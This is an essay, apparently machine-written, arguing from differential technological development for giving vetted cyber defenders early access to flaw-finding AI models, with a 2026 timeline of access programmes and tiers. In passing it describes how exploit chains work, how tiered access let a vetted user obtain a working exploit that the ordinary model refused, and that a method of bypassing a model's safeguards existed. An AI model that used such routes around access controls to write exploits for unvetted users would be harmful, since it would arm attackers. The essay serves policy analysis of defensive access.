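# Differential technological development as the case for giving cyber defenders AI capabilities first

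## Software flaws, patches and early access to AI models

Differential technological development is the idea that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Computer security became a test case for this idea in 2026, when several AI models could find errors in software, and turn them into attacks, better than all but the most skilled human specialists. The companies that built the models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld the models' full abilities from general sale and gave selected defenders access first. These were makers of operating systems and browsers, security firms, a bank, and later power and water companies. The developers hoped these organisations would repair their software before criminals and hostile states had equally good tools.

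Whether giving defenders early access to AI models can work depends a good deal on what happens to a software flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last user installs the patch, which can be decades later.

### From coding error to installed patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. Many errors, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because they are of no use to an attacker. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects users only after they install it.

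OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes, for example, a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the small programs embedded in web pages. To run them fast, V8 translates them into machine code and leaves out safety checks that it has calculated to be unnecessary. In this case it left out a necessary check because it treated the result of converting an undefined value to a whole number as small, when the result could be enormous.

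Suppose the program then uses that number to pick an item from a list of ten. A bounds check would normally block a request for item four million. But V8 could wrongly treat the number as in range and remove that check as well, so the program would read or overwrite whatever lay that far from the start of the list in memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten may be able to run their own code. Chrome confines such code to a sandbox, a walled-off area, so the attacker would generally need a second flaw to get further. Attackers often have to chain several flaws together in this way.

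Most flaws begin as honest mistakes of this kind, though attackers occasionally plant one by contributing code to a project or breaking into a supplier. A flaw then usually goes unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. An AI model found the flaw after 27 years, during which anyone who knew of it could have remotely crashed a machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

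A flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to work on it, and no patch exists. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that finds the flaw first can exploit it secretly until someone else notices, even against targets that have installed every available update.

A defender who finds a flaw before an attacker does must then confirm it. Suspicious code may be harmless, perhaps because no outsider can reach it. The finder has to reproduce the misbehaviour, work out whether an attacker could trigger it and judge how much damage would follow. This often means writing a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the problem. The flaw remains unpatched during this work, and someone else may find it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Anyone who steals the proof of concept also has most of a working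 attack.

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and publishes it only after an agreed time. OpenAI's researchers did this with the V8 flaw. Google fixed it and gave it the number CVE-2026-15903, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

People who find a software flaw usually give its maker 90 days to patch it before they publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish that limit. If the maker releases a patch within the 90 days, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. If there is no patch by the deadline, the team publishes them anyway. For a flaw that attackers are already using, its limit is seven days. These limits are customs,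 not law, and other finders set different ones. Finders set deadlines because some companies used to leave privately reported flaws unfixed indefinitely, and they wait before publishing because details published before a patch help attackers most.

People who find software flaws sometimes want credit, or want to show that they aren't exaggerating, before they can safely share details. For this reason, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents describing flaws that hadn't yet been fixed. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that the two match.

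During the disclosure window, the danger is that the flaw leaks or someone else rediscovers it. (Strictly, a flaw stops being a zero-day once the software's makers know about it, but many people keep using the word until a patch is out.) Once the patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and infer the flaw. With open-source software, anyone can read the changed lines directly. The flaw is now an n-day, which means it is publicly known or already patched but still open wherever the patch is missing. The "n" stands for the number of days since the flaw became known. An attacker with an n-day doesn't need to discover a flaw, only to find unpatched machines.

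Some owners install patches very late. Chrome downloads its own updates and needs only a restart, but the computer that controls a pump at a water works may need the supplier's approval and a planned shutdown. For some old equipment, the supplier has stopped making patches. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how, in the meantime, network companies can filter out the traffic that an attack would probably use, while monitoring firms watch for signs that someone is already exploiting the flaw. These stopgaps reduce the exposure, but each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

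### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

Attackers and defenders both look for software flaws by reading unfamiliar code, forming a suspicion and testing it. Their work differs only after they find a flaw, when the defender reports it and the attacker keeps it secret. Even exploits have defensive uses. A maintainer with forty reports to deal with may want proof that a flaw is serious, and a company that has just patched its servers may want to attack them to check that the patch works.

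A request to an AI model often looks the same whoever makes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a conscientious developer or from someone who has stolen the code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for the same reason. An AI developer can train a model to refuse such requests and add classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen for suspicious activity. But filters strict enough to stop attackers also stop a lot of legitimate security work.

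OpenAI's May post illustrates the problem using a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, that had been public since December 2025. A user asked for a working exploit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a user OpenAI had vetted, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, also agreed to run it against a live address.

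The difference in this example was the user's standing with OpenAI. Differential access means shaping who can use a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The leading developers built programmes around it during 2026.

### Who received which models in 2026

OpenAI started with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, when its strongest model for security work was GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who passed OpenAI's checks would get fewer refusals, and research teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive use of its models.

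Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, followed on 7 April. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. The announcement named twelve organisations: Anthropic itself; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits.

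Anthropic described Project Glasswing as "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes". It considered the work urgent because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. A shorter Anthropic page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, refers to giving defenders "a head start". The company did not intend the restriction on access to be permanent, and its eventual goal was to let its users deploy models of this class safely and at scale.

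A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but only customers in the highest tiers would get the new model, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

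On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in sectors that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

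Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public on 9 June. Its safeguards redirected some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that Anthropic had set these safeguards conservatively and expected them to divert some legitimate security work too. Glasswing members could upgrade to a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.

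Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

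In August both companies changed how they gave access. On the 10th OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, then GPT-5.6-Cyber. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 per cent of requests under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

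On 21 August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. The product returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but customers cannot question Mythos 5 directly. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model.

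On 6 October Anthropic reorganised direct access into three tiers under its existing Cyber Verification Program. All three include Mythos models. The table gives the terms from the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. In the table, penetration testing and red teaming both mean attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
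|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Organisations whose testers can show credentials or past work | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | The same kinds of testing on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

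Existing Glasswing members were to move to Specialized Access. Applicants for any tier must verify their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, while work for customers needs a separate application. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 tasks that gives some idea of how the tiers differ. With Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for a user outside the programme, 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access.

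Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that sends engineers as well as models to operators of critical infrastructure. It also announced free security scans for open-source projects that sign up. OpenAI released its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first only to a small group within Daybreak Red. By then Google had its own scheme, the Fairwind Program. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that the scheme offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work.

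## Differential technological development and its application to AI access

The reasoning behind these programmes predates the models by more than twenty years. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might destroy itself. He thought the most likely sudden catastrophe was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone might release microscopic robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until nothing living remained. Bostrom expected such robots to be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so the weapon would probably exist for a dangerous period before the defence did.

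He did not think a ban could cover that period. A technology with large commercial potential is very hard to suppress in a world of many independent states, especially if making it doesn't require rare materials or a big factory. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating robots could cause human extinction.

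Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps which of them comes first. His proposal, differential technological development, meant "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In nanotechnology, he thought defences should be in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers. In biotechnology, he thought people should speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they can.

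### The completion conjecture and the record of bans

The principle assumes what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. Funding one line of research ahead of another changes when a capability arrives, but it doesn't permanently prevent the neglected capability, because instruments and general understanding keep improving until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

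Bostrom allowed that the conjecture might be false, because some capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might never develop one that they could have had. But if the conjecture is roughly right, the order in which technologies arrive is one of the few things people can still choose, and it can matter a great deal. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent them after long sea voyages began. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed European ships to the Americas.

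The case for equipping cyber defenders first requires only that some attackers would obtain comparable AI models within a few years, whatever any one developer did. This is a much weaker assumption than the full conjecture.

Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or control technologies and found none that was completely effective. Bans worked better where the technology required large, costly and visible facilities, where hardly anyone wanted it, or where one authority could decide and enforce. Governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the materials and components. Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held because demand is low. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to carry or send across a border.

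Advanced AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons but easier to control than encryption. Only a few companies can train one, and they need data centres that would be very hard to hide, which makes control easier. But the finished model is a set of files that a thief could copy and run elsewhere, and many people would like to have it. Restrictions on such a technology would probably delay its spread for a while and then fail.

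Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also cites ASML, which has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The US government pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to match the machines. His correction seems fair, because slowing dangerous technologies was half of Bostrom's definition, and ten years would be a long time to build defences.

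### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's statement was only a few paragraphs long. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to turn it into something governments and research funders could use. Their model was climate policy, where states have promoted low-emission energy so that it can displace fossil fuels. Sandberg, one of the five authors, notes in his own chapter that the price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent each time total shipments to date double. Early buyers therefore made solar power competitive sooner.

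In their summary of the paper, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the five distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another:

- A **safety technology** changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for instance, engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks whose purpose is to stop unauthorised people from using them. (Sandberg adds that many in the armed forces resented the locks, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.)
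- A **defensive technology** leaves the dangerous thing as it is and reduces the harm it can do, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- A **substitute technology** offers similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

Computer security has safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Training an AI model to refuse requests for exploits is a safety technology. A patch is a defensive technology because it makes the attacker's tools useless against the flaw it fixes, without changing the tools themselves. Some newer programming languages, such as Rust, are substitutes for older ones because they prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes past the end of a list.

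To apply the principle, people must be able to foresee what a technology will do, or at least recognise it in time, and have some way to hasten or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. They offered it as one way of finding policy options, which governments would have to weigh against other considerations. They renamed the approach in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

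Sandberg is more specific about when differential development is likely to work. The protective technology should act directly on the problem, build on an existing standard technique, and spread easily, and people should be able to agree on whether it has worked. One of his clearest examples is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, but cryptographers can see this coming, so they can design and install replacements before anyone builds the machine. The prospects are worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are numerous and mixed, and an AI model that can read, write and attack almost any software is plainly a general-purpose technology.

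### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a related philosophy called d/acc, which he expands in *d/acc* (2025) as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he prefers technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm. But he is enthusiastic about technology in general and wants to accelerate it, whereas Bostrom put as much weight on holding dangerous technologies back.

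Buterin also cares about who controls the defences. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, he thinks a society that develops defensively is fairer because its decentralisation discourages attacks on others.

Because Buterin prefers decentralisation, his d/acc and Bostrom's principle can favour different ways of giving defenders access to AI. A free tool that lets any volunteer repair their own code would fit both. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and lets selected organisations use it could be following Bostrom's principle, provided it chooses responsible ones. This arrangement would fit d/acc much less well, because the defenders would depend on the company's permission.

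### Objections to choosing an order

Steering technology requires some idea of what it will do, and people have often predicted this badly. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who studied surfaces that do not reflect radar in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help develop a stealth bomber.

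Nielsen thinks a more basic problem is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A country with a missile shield may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, though many people regard it as a tool of tyranny. He also wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective.

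These examples mainly undermine long-range forecasts. Sandberg argues that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by Ćirković, proposes mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance, though whoever drew the map would face the same difficulty with forecasting. Nielsen more modestly suggests having several independent groups judge whether a line of work is protective and reassess it regularly. He also accepts that the answer is often fairly clear for technologies that already exist. That supports the defender-first case, because a developer can test a finished AI model on real software before deciding who gets it.

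Another difficulty is that protective and dangerous technologies develop out of each other. If a remedy depends on the technology whose harm it undoes, delaying that technology also delays the remedy. A funder can partly account for this by considering what a technology makes possible as well as what it does directly. Even so, a delay is only useful if people can do protective work in the meantime. This is a serious restriction in software security, because nobody can repair a flaw before finding it, and some flaws may go unnoticed until someone uses an advanced model to examine the code. Postponing the model for everyone would postpone those repairs too, so defenders need access to it during the delay.

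Someone also has to choose which technologies to develop first. Nielsen observes that the principle relies on more technology to solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power towards the people who understand and build it. These people may have motives besides public safety.

Protective work doesn't need everyone's agreement. Sandberg starts from what he and others call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many actors can take a harmful step alone. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous release is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories it is 92 per cent. The same arithmetic helps beneficial projects, because a protective technology needs only one funder to see its value, even if most don't.

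The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a warning by Sandbrink and colleagues that delaying a technology may be difficult unless a single actor, or a few coordinating ones, leads its development. A company that gives defenders early access to an AI model is trying both to help defenders and to delay attackers. It can do a good deal for defenders on its own, but it can't delay attackers on its own unless it is well ahead of its rivals.

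### When both sides want the same model

Bostrom's main examples involve two technologies, such as a vaccine and a biological weapon, where the aim is to develop the vaccine first. An AI model that can find and exploit security flaws is a single technology, so the developer instead gives defenders access before everyone else.

Bostrom wrote that developments helping offence and defence equally are neutral for security unless responsible countries make them, in which case they increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. Project Glasswing is close to this exception, with vetted organisations in place of responsible countries.

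*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model in which the order of users does all the work. Large organisations, which the model treats as the source of protection, have capabilities *A*. Small organisations, which it treats as the source of danger, have capabilities *a*, which are what the large ones had *T* years earlier. If capabilities grow at a rate *g* each year, then *A* is (1 + *g*)ᵀ times as large as *a*. Let *s* be the share of capabilities that are useful for safety and *o* the share that are useful for offence. Then:

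safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = *sA* ÷ *oa* = (*s* ÷ *o*) × (1 + *g*)ᵀ

The ratio rises with the length of the lag. It also rises with the speed of progress, because a ten-year lag leaves small organisations further behind when science moves fast. Both results hold even if science produces far more offensive technology than protective technology.

AI could erode this advantage by giving small organisations some fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large ones used to have. The denominator of the ratio then becomes *o*(*a* + *x*(*A* − *a*)). Suppose *s* and *o* are equal and large organisations start with four times the capabilities of small ones, so the ratio is 4. If AI closes a fifth of the gap, the ratio falls to 2.5, and if it closes half, to 1.6. If it closes the whole gap, the ratio falls to 1 and the lag no longer gives any protection.

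In these terms, differential access is an attempt to keep *x* small for attackers. The model's weak point is its assumption that large organisations protect and small ones threaten. A hostile intelligence agency is a large organisation, and a single volunteer may maintain a widely used program. An AI developer therefore can't decide who gets access by size, and has to find out who the users are and what they intend to do.

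The type of tool also matters. A tool that receives a report of a confirmed flaw and writes a patch is a defensive technology of the kind Sandbrink and colleagues describe. Bostrom's principle applies to it without adjustment, so the sooner everyone has it, the better. Attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw, but they can do that without the tool, so keeping it from them would achieve almost nothing.

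A tool that only finds flaws is closer to what Bostrom called neutral, because a maintainer and a criminal who ran it on the same code would get the same list. If both receive the tool on the same day, the maintainer has to race to patch the flaws before the criminal exploits them. If the maintainer receives it six months earlier, they can patch the flaws on the list, and the patches will still be in place when the criminal gets the tool. Giving defenders the tool first is therefore a way to get software repaired before the ability to find flaws becomes widespread. The head start has lasting value only if defenders use it to make repairs.

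The principle fits a tool that builds exploits least well. Defenders can use exploits, but an exploit protects nobody by itself and is still worth stealing after a defender has finished with it. A developer who followed Bostrom would mostly hold this tool back, lending it only to the few defenders who can show they need it to get flaws fixed.

The same AI model can often do all of these jobs. To write a correct patch, a model has to work out what is wrong with the code, which is also a good part of building an exploit. A developer therefore can't promote patch writing and delay exploit building as cleanly as a government can fund vaccines and outlaw biological weapons. But it can partly separate the two by building a narrower product around the model, such as Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security. Customers then get a mostly protective tool without the model's general capability.

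Extending the principle from which technologies to develop first to which users should get them first seems legitimate, at least for finding flaws. But an AI developer that does this takes on a heavier burden than a government that funds a vaccine. The developer has to judge the users correctly, trust them to make repairs, and keep the model away from everyone else in the meantime. The government doesn't have to keep the vaccine out of enemy hands, or worry much if some recipients do nothing further with it.

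### Differential access: promote, manage or deny

A 2025 report for AI developers and policymakers developed such a policy in detail and called it differential access. It argued that when developers decided how widely to release a cybersecurity capability, they tended to consider how people might misuse it but did not systematically ask whether important defenders could safely adopt it. Many defenders also lacked the money and expertise to use AI tools that were already available. The report therefore combined restrictions on attackers with help for defenders in three approaches, with a gradual shift from one to the next as models become more dangerous.

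| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already offer | Everyone, or a wide range of defenders, with subsidies or early access for important ones | Little oversight, so attackers can use the tools too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk ones, and some that are riskier | Users in tiers, with fewer safeguards for those whom the developer trusts more | Complicated to run, slow for legitimate users, and likely to favour rich organisations |
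| Deny by default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few vetted defenders under close monitoring | Most defenders, including capable independent researchers, get nothing |

The choice depends first on how capable the model is. The 2025 report suggests a scale like that of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skills of a well-resourced state. Developers should go by the model's highest score in any area, so they should treat a model that scores 2 for one kind of task and 5 for another as a 5.

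Whoever grants access should also consider which defenders can use a powerful model well and keep it secure, and which are so important that an attack on them would harm many other people. The maker of a major operating system meets both criteria. A small water utility may be just as critical to the people it serves, but have no staff who could use the model. It may then be better to give access to the utility's software suppliers and security contractors, whose work protects many similar organisations.

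The developer's goal matters as well. A model good at finding unknown flaws would help a software maker more than it would help the team that responds to break-ins at a power company. One of the sample schemes in the 2025 report is quite close to the later Project Glasswing. In it, developers bring together a small, trusted group of "keystone defenders" to reduce the number of flaws in software. Another scheme is for models so dangerous that hardly anyone should use them. The operator, perhaps a government, would keep the model to itself and stage attacks on other organisations as a service, to show them how they would fare against a hostile state.

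Even under deny by default, developers should normally look for some defenders to help, because withholding a model from everyone could create an "offensive overhang". If a company locks away a new model that it considers too dangerous for anyone, attackers can still use slightly less advanced open-weight models, steal a stronger model or, if they work for a capable state, train their own. Defenders who obey the rules meanwhile keep using older tools. The longer this continues, the more flaws there may be that attackers can find and defenders can't.

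This argument depends on the assumption that attackers will get similar models anyway. If one developer had a lasting monopoly and nobody could steal its model, withholding the model from everyone would leave defenders no more exposed than before. No developer was in that position by late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all offering advanced models to vetted defenders.

The overhang is also a problem for defenders who are left off the list. A hospital without access to the model benefits from an operating-system maker's access only if the maker's patches reach the hospital's computers. For any software it uses that no approved organisation has examined, the hospital faces much the same overhang as if the developer had given the model to nobody. Restricting access is easiest to justify when the chosen defenders repair software that many other people use.

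### Staged release, secrecy, non-proliferation and the adaptation buffer

Developers also hold models back for other reasons. In a staged release, they gradually let more people use a model and look for problems before each expansion. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic theory paper, gives two reasons for expanding a technology slowly: people can learn how harmful it is, and they have more time to reduce the harm, for example through new laws or safety research. In the paper's mathematical model, the technology can change from a bad state to a good one as people develop countermeasures, but this may take longer if the technology is already widely used.

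Neither reason depends much on who gets access first. A developer might learn a great deal about a model from a thousand randomly chosen customers. But choosing customers at random would not give defenders a head start, and it might do harm if some of those customers were criminals.

Secrecy means hiding the capability itself, or the knowledge of how to reproduce it. Under a 1952 US law, the government can order inventors to keep a patent secret if publication would harm national security, and Sandberg thinks the system has effectively kept technologies out of the public domain. An AI developer that hid a powerful model might slow down its imitators, but defenders would have no warning that they needed to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI announced what their models could do while limiting who could use them. The details of unpatched flaws stayed secret, but that is normal in coordinated disclosure.

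Non-proliferation policies aim to limit a capability to a few actors, often indefinitely, as with nuclear weapons. Bostrom proposed a temporary version for nanotechnology. If one laboratory had built the crucial machine and others were close behind, he thought states should prevent it from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place, using force as a last resort against a country that refused to cooperate. Differential access also aims to get defences ready first, but by far weaker means. An AI company can refuse a customer but cannot stop a foreign rival from training a similar model, so it has to plan for that happening.

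The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, whether or not any policy makes use of that time. There is usually some buffer even if nobody restricts anything, because the first system to do something difficult tends to be expensive, and cheaper imitations take a while to appear. Society can use the time to prepare, for example by replacing old equipment or training staff, and many of these preparations don't require access to the new model.

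Defenders' head start is usually shorter than the adaptation buffer. Suppose a developer demonstrates a flaw-finding model in January and gives it to defenders in March. A hostile state has an equivalent by July, and anyone can download one by December. The buffer lasts eleven months, from January to December. The defenders' head start is nine months against people who wait for the download, but only four against the hostile state. If the developer spent three more months choosing its partners and gave them the model in June, their head start against the state would fall to one month, though the buffer would still be eleven.

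## The defender-first argument in five premises

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect attackers to have equally good models before long, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls worldwide availability almost certain. But that forecast alone doesn't show that early access will protect anyone, because a defender could have a powerful model for a year and repair nothing, or repair only flaws that no attacker would have found.

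The conclusion the companies want is that people are safer if selected defenders get the model first than if everyone gets it at once. To reach it, the argument needs five premises:

1. Overlap: defenders who use the model find many of the flaws that attackers would later find.
2. Time: attackers have no equally good tool until the head start ends.
3. Repair: within that time, software makers fix the flaws that defenders have found, and users install the fixes.
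4. Worth: closing some flaws reduces harm even though others remain open.
5. Cost: defenders without access lose less by waiting than people gain from the repairs.

If any of these premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. A premise can also hold for one kind of software and fail for another. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Most copies of Firefox update themselves, so those fixes probably reached users quickly, but fixes to the software that runs a water pump would not.

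### How each premise could fail

Finding many flaws doesn't show that defenders' discoveries overlap with attackers'. By June 2026, the members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. If attackers with an equal model would have found 10,000 different ones, fixing the first set would leave them with all of theirs. The relevant measure is the attacker's arsenal, which Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* defines as the flaws the attacker has found minus those the defender has also found. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave one reason to doubt the overlap when it warned that defenders may be unable to afford the best models for all their code, while an attacker can pick one part and search it thoroughly.

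The head start has to be long enough for defenders to find flaws, makers to fix them, and users to install the patches. Suppose defenders need one month to find a set of flaws, makers need two more to confirm and fix them, and users take another three to install the patches. A six-month head start is just long enough. If it lasts only three months, the patches exist but hardly anyone has installed them. Attackers can then find the same flaws with their new model or by reading the patches. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

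If an AI model were released to attackers and defenders on the same day, defenders would start at a disadvantage. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on releasing AI models, attributes this to attackers being able to exploit a flaw they find faster than defenders can patch it.

The repair premise can fail if either software makers or users don't do their part. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that faster discovery gives attackers more opportunities if the organisations that run the software can't deal with the flaws. Hospitals and utilities can rarely stop their systems to patch everything, though temporary filters count as a partial repair. Some evidence about makers is encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that Linux distributions, which package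 open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix.

In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine but doesn't cure anyone. They worry that developers have thought more about who gets a model than about what happens afterwards. Both had worked on *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the report that set out the promote, manage and deny approaches.

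The worth premise is that people are usually safer when defenders find the right flaws and everyone installs the fixes in time. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, points out that a patch can permanently stop attackers from using a flaw. But the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats defenders' old complaint that they have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attacker with 200 ways into a hospital does as much damage as one with 300, closing the other 100 has achieved nothing.

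One premise is that limiting access disadvantages people outside the programme, who have to use weaker models in the meantime. OpenAI argued in April that limiting access to a very small group "misses the central challenge", because criminals already have useful models and won't wait. Ee and Kraprayoon add that a delay also holds up benefits unrelated to security and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about a model they can't use.

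### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how the overlap and repair premises combine. The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how the parts affect one another. Let *A* be the number of flaws that attackers would find in some body of software once they have an equal model. Let *o* be the share of those flaws that defenders find first, *r* the share of the defenders' finds that makers fix, and *u* the share of installations on which users have applied the patches. Then:

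flaws still usable against an average installation = *A* × (1 − *o* × *r* × *u*)

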